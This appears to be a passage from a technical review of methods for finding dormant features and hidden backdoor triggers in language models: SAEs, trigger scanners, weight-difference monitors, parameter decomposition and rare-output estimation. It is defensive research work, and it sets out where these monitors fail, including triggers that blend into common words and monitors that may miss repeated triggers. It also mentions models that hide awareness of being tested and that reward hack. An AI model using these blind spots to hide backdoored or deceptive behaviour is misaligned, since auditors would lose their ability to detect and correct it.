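Collecting new data can bring missing features back, which relaxing the hull constraint cannot do. New inputs may activate features that were dormant on the old ones, and an SAE trained on the recorded activations then has a chance of learning atoms for those features. However, it is hard to know which inputs to collect.

### One model, two datasets

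The choice of training text can matter more than the choice of model. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens.

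They compared the SAEs on the model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activation at the end of harmful instructions and at the end of harmless ones, which Arditi and colleagues had identified earlier. One atom from the chat SAE rebuilt this direction better than 32 atoms from the Pile SAE combined. Removing that atom's direction from the model's activations suppressed refusals on 100 harmful requests slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself.

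The usual quality checks would not have exposed the problem. These are the shares of variance that each SAE explained:

| | Tested on the Pile | Tested on chats |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the Pile | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained on chats | 74.2% | 81.2% |

On its own kind of text, the Pile SAE did about as well as the chat SAE did on chats.

Kissane and colleagues also trained SAEs on the base model, the version before chat training. An SAE trained on the base model's activations from chats reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations from the Pile.

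The Pile SAE did have a related latent, which responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Kissane et al. suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile to get their own latent, while harmful subjects are common enough. If so, the feature was rare on the Pile rather than dormant, and a larger dictionary might have found it. The evidence comes from one SAE per dataset on one small model. He et al. found latents that steer refusal in newer Qwen models using SAEs trained on educational web pages, so SAEs trained on web text can sometimes find this feature.

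### Growing a dataset from a few examples

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, developed a procedure for adapting an existing SAE to a narrow subject. For physics, it works as follows:

1. Take a small seed set, here 9,200 tokens of physics papers.
2. Use a retrieval model to turn the seed texts and the documents in a large web collection into vectors, and select the documents closest to the seeds. This gave 13.9 million tokens.
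3. Optionally, rerank the documents by how well their loss gradients line up with the gradient for the seed set. If they line up, a training step on the document should also lower the loss on the seeds.
4. Continue training the SAE on the selected text.

The baseline was the same SAE with further training on the whole web collection. Muhamed and colleagues replaced the activations of the language model Gemma 2B with each SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted physics text. The specialized SAEs did better than the baseline at the same number of active latents. Retrieval by meaning worked better than retrieval by shared keywords, particularly on physics questions written in a different format from the seeds. Reranking improved the results slightly.

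They also listed the ten tokens that each latent most strongly promotes in the model's output. The specialized SAE's lists covered more of the rare physics tokens than the baseline's. This suggests that the specialized SAE represents more of the rare physics concepts, but a latent can promote a token without representing the concept behind it.

A second experiment gives clearer numbers. A classifier had learned to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. The researchers removed latents related to gender and tested the classifier on men and women in both professions. They made the specialized SAEs from just five biographies, which they used to retrieve 8 million tokens. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the four groups:

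| Dictionary | Gender latents removed | Classifier also retrained |
|---|---|---|
| General SAE | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized SAE | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General SAE cut to an eighth of its latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| The same cut SAE, then specialized | 78.8% | 88.5% |

For the full-sized SAEs, specialization brought a gain of 12.5 percentage points, but retraining the classifier reduced it to half a point. The cut SAEs are more relevant because they were deliberately left without atoms for some features. Specialization restored most of the accuracy lost in the cut. However, the general SAE had no further training after the cut, so training on any text might have restored some of that accuracy. The experiment also doesn't test rare features, because gender and profession are common subjects.

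### What researchers need to know in advance

Retrieval needs a few examples of the subject (seeds) and a collection that contains more of it. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that poor seeds can produce an SAE that misses relevant concepts. Someone who has never thought of Welsh grammar won't supply Welsh seeds, and even Welsh seeds won't help if the collection contains no Welsh.

Reweighting needs no subject. Muhamed and colleagues replace the average loss over N training examples with a tilted loss,

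L̃ = (1/t) · log( (1/N) Σᵢ exp(t·Lᵢ) )

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i. When t is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. When t is very large, it is almost the largest loss in the batch. Suppose that 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5. The last example has 1% of the influence on training under the average, 36% at t = 1 and practically all of it at t = 10. The idea is the same as judging a hyperspectral fit by its worst pixel.

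On a very small language model, tilting reduced the largest errors on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. Tilting can help with rare features already in the data, but it will also give more weight to any other activation that the SAE reconstructs badly. It can't help with dormant features, because the data contains no examples of them to upweight.

Researchers have to describe a concern before they can generate inputs for it. Kissane and colleagues cite work by Bricken and colleagues, who added synthetic text about bioweapons to an SAE's training data. The SAE learned more latents about bioweapons, and classifiers that used its latents got better at detecting bioweapons content. This approach requires generated text that activates the feature. Text about bioweapons should activate bioweapons features, but an essay about backdoors won't activate the detector for a specific trigger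 unless it contains that trigger.

Researchers can also optimize an input to activate a chosen latent. One method starts with a short string, uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens for each position, tries a sample of them, keeps the best and repeats. The resulting input may help explain a latent that is rarely active on ordinary text. But the search starts from an existing latent, so it can't find a feature for which the dictionary has no latent.

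| Way of choosing data | Needed in advance |
|---|---|
| Retrieve text near seed examples | A few examples, and a collection that contains more |
| Reweight badly reconstructed examples | Data in which the feature is active |
| Generate text | A description of the concern |
| Optimize an input | A latent for the feature |

Researchers who have labelled examples of a concern may not need a dictionary. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for signs in Gemma 2's activations of whether a question could be answered, and found that probes trained directly on the activations outperformed SAE latents. A dictionary's main advantage is that it might reveal something nobody had thought to label, and targeted data collection does little to preserve that.

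### Searching for an unknown trigger

Trigger search tries to get the missing input from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft. It relies on the finding that backdoored models often memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Many of the outputs resemble the poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
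2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Split these strings into short sequences of tokens, place each one before a few ordinary questions, and score it. Keep the ten best candidates.
4. Check whether any of the ten changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

The score in step 3 combines three quantities:

score = γ·(attention to the candidate) + δ·(entropy) + ζ·(likelihood of the normal answer)

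Three measures tend to be low when the candidate is a real trigger: how much the model uses the candidate when processing the question's tokens, how uncertain its next-token predictions are, and how likely it still is to give the answer it would have given without the candidate. They are low because the model processes a real trigger largely separately from the question and then produces a narrow range of unusual answers.

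The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) trained to repeat a fixed hostile phrase, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code. In one of those, it found a string that triggered the behavior but did not resemble the true trigger. It detected 83% of the poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B with a fixed output, compared with 77% for an earlier detector, BAIT, and 42% for another, ICLScan.

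This counts as discovery because the scanner isn't told the trigger. For one of the 41 models, a Llama 2 7B model, the scanner recovered the trigger almost exactly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* found only related prompts for that same model, and they did not set off the backdoor.

But the 41 models all had the same trigger and the same hostile phrase, so they are not 41 independent tests. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would have about an even chance of flagging none of the 13.

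The scanner also depends partly on knowing what to look for. In step 4, Bullwinkel and colleagues checked for the fixed phrase by measuring how similar the answers to different questions became, and checked the code with a program that finds security holes. A backdoor that subtly changed medical advice would need another measure.

Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, which makes the search easier. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. Testing every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 is feasible, while testing all 10²⁵ five-token phrases is not. But sensitivity to partial triggers varied between models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

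A later benchmark shows how much a search can depend on its list of candidates. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The candidates in their most successful search were about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger. The search inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

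Those figures measure whether the search can pick the trigger out of a list known to contain it. The search also used the position where the trigger had appeared in training, and the behaviour to count had to be specified. Even so, it took about 3.6 million answers per combination. Trying every pair of tokens from a 100,000-token vocabulary in the same way would take 1.5 trillion answers.

Three searches that used gradients to construct a string, instead of testing strings from a list, never recovered the trigger. They found strings that jailbreak the model in other ways. Optimizing text to activate a latent could fail in the same way, because the resulting text might have little to do with what the latent normally represents.

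False alarms were a serious problem in some models. On the Qwen3 4B safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the model's verdict, so the trigger's first place meant nothing. In Qwen3 4B's refusal test, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues therefore added a second measurement for each candidate c,

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

where σ₁ describes how strongly small changes in the input alter the way the behaviour depends on the weights. Planted triggers usually brought ρ below 0.8 and most other successful strings did not, possibly because a trigger bypasses the model's refusal mechanism. Keeping only candidates below 0.8 removed most of the false leads and retained nearly all the triggers.

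Less demanding searches need only the model's text. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) feeds a model's output back to it as the next input. This method found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt. It raised two false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models, both in ordinary passages about surveillance. This suggests that the check looked for words related to the planted backdoor, and an auditor would not know which words to look for. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

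A dictionary can help find a trigger if it already covers that concept. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed response to certain subjects, then tried to identify the subject from the response. On prompts without the trigger, they calculated how the activations would have to change to make the response more likely, and which dictionary latents pointed in that direction. For a model that refused to discuss fruit, the top two latents concerned fruit and harvests. In a blind test, one researcher built a model that responded to astrology combined with prophetic language, and another identified the trigger knowing only the response.

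These tests favoured the dictionary because Qin and colleagues fine-tuned only the second half of each model and used an SAE from an earlier layer, where the backdoor could not have created a new feature. The method also failed in more realistic cases. It did not identify peanut allergies as what prompted one model's warnings about bananas. When the team started from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", a latent for Mars reached the top ten in only one of three layers.

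None of this requires a dictionary to already contain the trigger's detector, and a successful search could help add it. An auditor could put the recovered trigger into many prompts, record the activations and continue training the SAE on them. When the trigger is supplied, SAE latents can distinguish triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, as they did in *LLM Forensics* (2026).

### Waiting for the feature to activate

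A dormant feature must activate to affect what a model does. A company that runs the model could therefore monitor activations during real use and look for unfamiliar ones. It would not need to guess a backdoor's trigger, because whoever used the backdoor would supply it.

Reconstruction error is one possible warning sign of a missing feature, but there is little published evidence on how well it would work. Suppose an activation has a squared length of 100, of which an SAE normally fails to rebuild 20. Adding a new feature with a squared strength of 5, perpendicular to everything the SAE can rebuild, would raise the unexplained share from 20% to about 24%. In Kissane and colleagues' experiment, moving from Pile text to chats raised the Pile SAE's average unexplained share from 19% to 25%. An ordinary change in the type of text can thus have as large an effect as a new feature, so the check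 would need a separate baseline for each type. As in unmixing, a large residual shows that something unfamiliar is present without identifying it.

Muhamed and colleagues make a similar objection to using reconstruction error for rare concepts. They suggest labelling the latents for worrying concepts in advance and investigating when one activates strongly. These alarms are easier to interpret, but they cover only concepts for which someone has already found a latent.

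Probes have the same limitation. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, as it happens, reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a high score. The probes in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* have an AUROC above 0.99 and don't need examples of the trigger, but they need a description general enough to cover the bad behaviour.

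A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 could still raise many false alarms in deployment. If its scores for normal and triggered requests followed bell curves of the same width, a threshold that wrongly flagged one normal request in 10,000 would catch about a third of the triggered ones. If one request in a million contained the trigger, there would be about 300 false alarms for each real one. Reviewers would have to examine all of these alarms, or the company would need a second test to filter them.

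A newer approach translates activations into text, so nobody has to choose a concept first. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the model being studied. One copy describes an activation in words, the other rebuilds the activation from that description, and the two are trained together to make the rebuilt activation as accurate as possible. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output.

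This method is less restrictive than a fixed list of atoms, because a sentence can combine ideas in ways that no single latent does. But it is still data-anchored in the loose sense, because the describing copy isn't trained to describe features that were dormant on all the training activations. The copy starts with the original model's weights, which might help it interpret an unfamiliar activation, but testing this would require a feature confirmed to be absent from the training data.

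Monitors that read only a model's text may become less useful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that such changes make it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. But the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026).

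If an alarm catches an unfamiliar feature, engineers can rerun the request, write variations on it and use the new activations to extend the dictionary. To do this, the company has to keep users' text, or at least the requests that set off alarms. It also has to wait until someone uses the trigger. If a single request can cause the harm, such as a security hole inserted into a program, the alarm has to stop the model before it finishes its answer.

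## Can the weights reveal features that no data activates?

A model's weights contain the detector for a trigger before anyone uses the trigger, so someone who can read the weights may be able to find the detector without waiting for it to activate. Several methods start from the weights, but all of them use data at some step, and which step that is largely determines whether they can find a dormant feature.

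### Subtracting the base model

An auditor who has a fine-tuned model and its base model can subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights to get a difference ΔW for each weight matrix. For any input activation a, fine-tuning changes the matrix's output by ΔW·a.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for the main directions in this difference using singular value decomposition, the tool that remote sensing researchers use to compress pixels. It writes the matrix as a sum of steps, in order of size:

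ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each step measures the input along a direction v, multiplies the result by σ and writes it along a direction u. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 steps with the largest σ from each of two matrices in every layer. One matrix writes the output of the attention block, which moves information between tokens, and the other writes the output of the MLP block, which contains the neurons. A model with 32 layers therefore has 1,280 directions u to monitor.

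This calculation uses no text. It ranks directions by how much fine-tuning changed the weights along each one, so a trigger's direction can rank near the top even if the auditor has no text that contains the trigger. By contrast, when the decomposition is applied to pixels, it overlooks rare materials because it favours whatever is common in the image.

The directions are unlabeled, and they may not match single features. If fine-tuning added two equally strong features with almost perpendicular directions, each singular vector would be an equal mix of the two, about 45° from each. If one feature were instead twice as strong as the other, each singular vector would be within about two degrees of a different feature's direction.

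Blends matter less for monitoring, which is the method's main use. The monitor records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between ordinary activations and each direction, and flags any request that falls outside this range. Zhong and Raghunathan set the ranges with real and synthetic chats, then tested backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests:

| Training method | Triggered answers flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
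|---|---|---|
| Low-rank fine-tuning, four trigger types | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Low-rank fine-tuning, multiple triggers | 66.7% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, three trigger types | 93.3–100% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |

In every setup except the one at 66.7%, the monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered prompts before the model had written anything. It also did better than a simpler check that measures the overall size of the activation difference between the two models. On five models trained with poisoned feedback, the simpler check caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts at a 2% false alarm rate, while the weight-based monitor caught at least 98.7%.

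The paper's introduction gives the range as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the setup at 66.7%. Zhong and Raghunathan think the monitor did badly there because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the chats that set the normal ranges. It did much better with other trigger words. The monitor could also miss repeated attacks, because it widens the normal range after each flagged request, so a trigger may look normal the second time it is used.

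False alarms become rarer as traffic grows. After n requests, the next one has about a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low on any given direction. With 1,280 directions and a million requests, the false alarm rate is at most about 0.26%. If one request in a million contained a trigger, there could still be about 2,600 false alarms for each real alarm.

Low-rank fine-tuning may be an easy case because it restricts ΔW to a small number of steps. If that number is 20 or fewer, the monitor covers everything that fine-tuning added to those matrices. In a large, varied round of fine-tuning, a backdoor might not rank among the top 20. The method was less reliable on models trained to forget a subject, where it flagged between 36% and 95% of answers about that subject.

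To discover unknown behaviours, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chat transcripts through three public models and asked GPT-5.1 to summarize the transcripts with the most extreme similarity to each direction. The summaries suggested that Qwen 2.5 7B had learned to use emoji, and in a follow-up test it used them in 50% of suitable answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that this audit method cannot find a backdoor if none of the transcripts contain its trigger, because the transcripts then don't show what the backdoor's direction does, even though that direction is on the list.

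The method also needs a base model without the backdoor. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed a model's own weights instead of the difference between its weights and the base model's, detection was perfect for some models and nearly random for others.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier AI agents can identify anomalous weight edits of the kind that plant a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons. But *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that no efficient test of the weights can detect certain backdoors in image classifiers, under a standard assumption about computational hardness.

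### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that singular value decomposition cannot identify mechanisms in superposition and works on only one layer at a time. It introduces attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits all of a model's weights into components that the model uses on different inputs. The method doesn't need a base model, but it takes a lot of memory because each component is as large as the whole model.

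Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the approach cheaper by splitting each weight matrix W into small pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads along V and writes along U, like a step in the singular value decomposition. But the subcomponents don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. Training combines three goals:

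1. **Faithfulness.** The subcomponents should add up to W. The loss is the squared difference.
2. **Reconstruction.** For a sample input x, a small network estimates the importance g(x) of each subcomponent, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g(x) and 1, and penalizes any change in the model's output.
3. **Minimality.** Training penalizes high values of g(x), so that each input relies on few subcomponents.

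If a subcomponent has an importance of 0 on some input, removing any part of it, alone or together with other unimportant subcomponents, should not change the output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested the method on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered those mechanisms.

Only faithfulness can be measured without data. Reconstruction and minimality depend on sample inputs, and a small example shows the consequence for a dormant mechanism. Suppose a layer receives two numbers, one for French and one for a trigger, and passes both on unchanged. If no sample contains the trigger, every sample input has the form (t, 0). The layer's weight matrix can then be split as follows, with any value of α (semicolons separate the rows):

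[1, 0; 0, 1] = [1, α; 0, 0] + [0, −α; 0, 1]

On the samples, the first piece transmits French and the second does nothing, so the loss is the same for every α. With α = 0, the pieces are the layer's true mechanisms. With α = 3, the piece that an auditor would label "French" responds three times as strongly to the trigger as to French, and the second piece writes in a direction 72° from the correct direction.

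Parameter decomposition therefore has a milder version of the blind spot. A dormant mechanism cannot vanish as it can from an SAE's dictionary, because the pieces have to add up to the weights. But the samples don't determine how training divides the mechanism between pieces, and they give no clue to its purpose. (In a real model, sample activations would probably have small components along the trigger's direction too, which would restrict α somewhat.)

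Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a newer version, VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They used the resulting subcomponents to manually edit how the model predicts emotions, which is evidence that at least some of them correspond to real mechanisms. Instead of removing subcomponents at random, VPD uses an adversarial search for the combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal does the most damage. This is a stricter test, but the search varies only which subcomponents are removed, not the inputs, so it cannot add a trigger that is missing from the sample text.

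VPD also keeps a remainder, Δ, for weights that the subcomponents don't account for. A dormant mechanism could end up in this remainder or in subcomponents that are never important on the samples. An auditor could examine both, which is an advantage over relying on reconstruction error, since a dormant feature doesn't affect it. But the remainder and these subcomponents would also contain the mechanisms for many harmless rare features, and possibly weights that do nothing useful.

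### Reading single neurons

A model's neurons are a ready-made way to divide up much of its weights. In models such as Llama and Gemma, each neuron has three weight vectors. For an input x, its activation is

z = σ(w_gate·x) × (w_in·x)

and it adds z·w_out to the activation that the layer passes on. The function σ is close to zero when its input is strongly negative, so w_gate largely determines whether the neuron fires. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 altogether. Anyone with the weights can list every one of them, including any that never fire.

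Such a list is useful only if individual neurons have understandable functions, and recent evidence for this is fairly strong. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAE latents do.

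In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on neurons in a larger Qwen model and describe each neuron in words. Using a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

Some researchers are unconvinced, including Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he thinks more than 99.99% of what happens inside the best models is still not understood. Both views could be right, since researchers could know what most neurons respond to and still know much less about how the model combines them.

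Dormant features are hard to describe mainly because most descriptions come from text on which the neuron fires. Such descriptions can also miss a familiar neuron's rare functions. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second function for tornadoes. If backdoor training added a trigger to a neuron like this, its label would be plausible but omit the trigger.

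It is easier to find what a silent neuron would output, because w_out is fixed. Shone and Dunlap interpret these output vectors with a tool they call the J-lens. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes a common method of reading output vectors more plausible.

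Finding out what would make a silent neuron fire is harder. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, introduced ROTATE, which splits a neuron's weight vector w into readable parts without running the model. It relies on the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for every token. Multiplying w by this matrix also gives a score for every token, and ROTATE looks for a nearby direction v on which a few tokens stand out sharply:

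minimize −λ·log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(w, v)

Kurtosis is high when most scores are close to average and a few are extreme. The other terms keep v close to w. After finding one direction, ROTATE masks that direction's most prominent tokens and searches again, up to 50 times.

To test the directions, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one and write texts that did or didn't match the description. A direction passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more strongly. These are the shares that passed, for 100 random neurons per layer:

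| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Better of two SAE methods | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Chance | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |

This is good evidence that the weights alone contain readable information about what activates a neuron. But it doesn't show that someone could interpret a neuron that never fires, because the descriptions used data. For each direction, the language model saw the 50 most prominent tokens and the best-matching passages from a sample of two million tokens. A dormant direction would have no good matches, so only the list of tokens would help.

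ROTATE has two further weaknesses as a way to find triggers. It can describe a direction only in terms of single tokens, but a detector for a five-token phrase may read a combination that earlier layers have computed, with no clear connection to any token. It also masks known glitch tokens because their extreme weights interfere with the search, but an attacker could choose one of those tokens as a trigger.

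An auditor could experiment with text, starting from the tokens. Tigges and colleagues used agents that could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token dataset, so a good description can help find inputs that the available data lacks. For a silent neuron, an agent could try texts suggested by the weights and keep those that bring the neuron closer to firing. This should work better for a meaningful trigger than for an arbitrary string.

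However, a backdoor doesn't have to create a silent neuron. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with their base models and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pre-training. They report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They selected neurons using both the J-lens and the passages that activate each neuron most, so this step also relied on data. The comparison also needs the base model.

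### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

An auditor might settle for knowing how often a model would do something harmful, without finding the feature responsible. The simplest way to estimate this is to run the model many times and count the harmful outputs. But if the model produces such an output on only one in a billion inputs, a million runs will almost certainly give an estimate of zero.

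Gabriel Wu and Hilton compared ways to do better in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). One of them, quadratic logit decomposition, combines parts of different activations:

1. Run the model on n ordinary inputs and record the final activation each time, just before the model computes its token scores.
2. Rescale the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
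3. Choose a direction that leads toward the rare output. Split each activation into a part aᵢ along this direction and a remainder bᵢ.
4. Combine every aᵢ with every bⱼ, and calculate the share of these n² combinations that would produce the rare output.

With 10,000 inputs there are 100 million combinations, so the method can estimate probabilities far below one in 10,000.

The main alternative is importance sampling, which changes the inputs to make the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. If a token normally appears in one input in a million and the sampler puts it in one in ten, each occurrence counts for only 1/100,000. Wu and Hilton tried one version that uses gradients to choose tokens and another that moves through possible inputs in random steps. These are the average errors on two small models, over eight kinds of input such as English text, Spanish text and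 computer code (lower is better):

| Estimator | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Importance sampling, gradients | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Importance sampling, random steps | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Importance sampling was more accurate on average, but it has to find inputs that produce the output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that it often finds none for the rarest outputs, so its estimate falls to zero. It also requires the exact probability of every input, which is unknown for real users' requests.

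Quadratic logit decomposition doesn't have to find such an input, but it assumes that the two parts of an activation are independent. The rescaling only makes them uncorrelated, and according to the 2026 paper, the resulting errors are mainly overestimates for rare events. A more basic limitation, shared with dictionaries anchored to data, is that the method misses features that were never active in the recorded activations. Every aᵢ and bⱼ comes from one of those activations, so combining them in new ways can't add a dormant feature's contribution.

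The 2026 paper also describes breaking a rare event into stages. If s is a score that rises as the model gets closer to the output, and s₁ < s₂ < s₃ are thresholds, then

P(s > s₃) = P(s > s₁) × P(s > s₂ given s > s₁) × P(s > s₃ given s > s₂)

Five stages with a probability of 1% each give an overall probability of one in ten billion, and each stage is common enough to measure. Measuring in stages suits an output that the model approaches gradually. It could work for a backdoor that responds to part of its trigger, but not for one that responds only to the whole trigger, because there are no intermediate stages to measure.

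Even an exact estimate could mislead, because it depends on which inputs the auditor considers likely. If all 10²⁵ possible five-token phrases were equally likely, a backdoor that responds to one of them would add only 10⁻²⁵ to the probability of the harmful output, and an auditor would reasonably ignore it. But an attacker who knows the phrase can produce the output on every attempt. For the estimate to reflect this risk, the auditor would have to give the trigger a much higher probability than other phrases, which requires already suspecting it.
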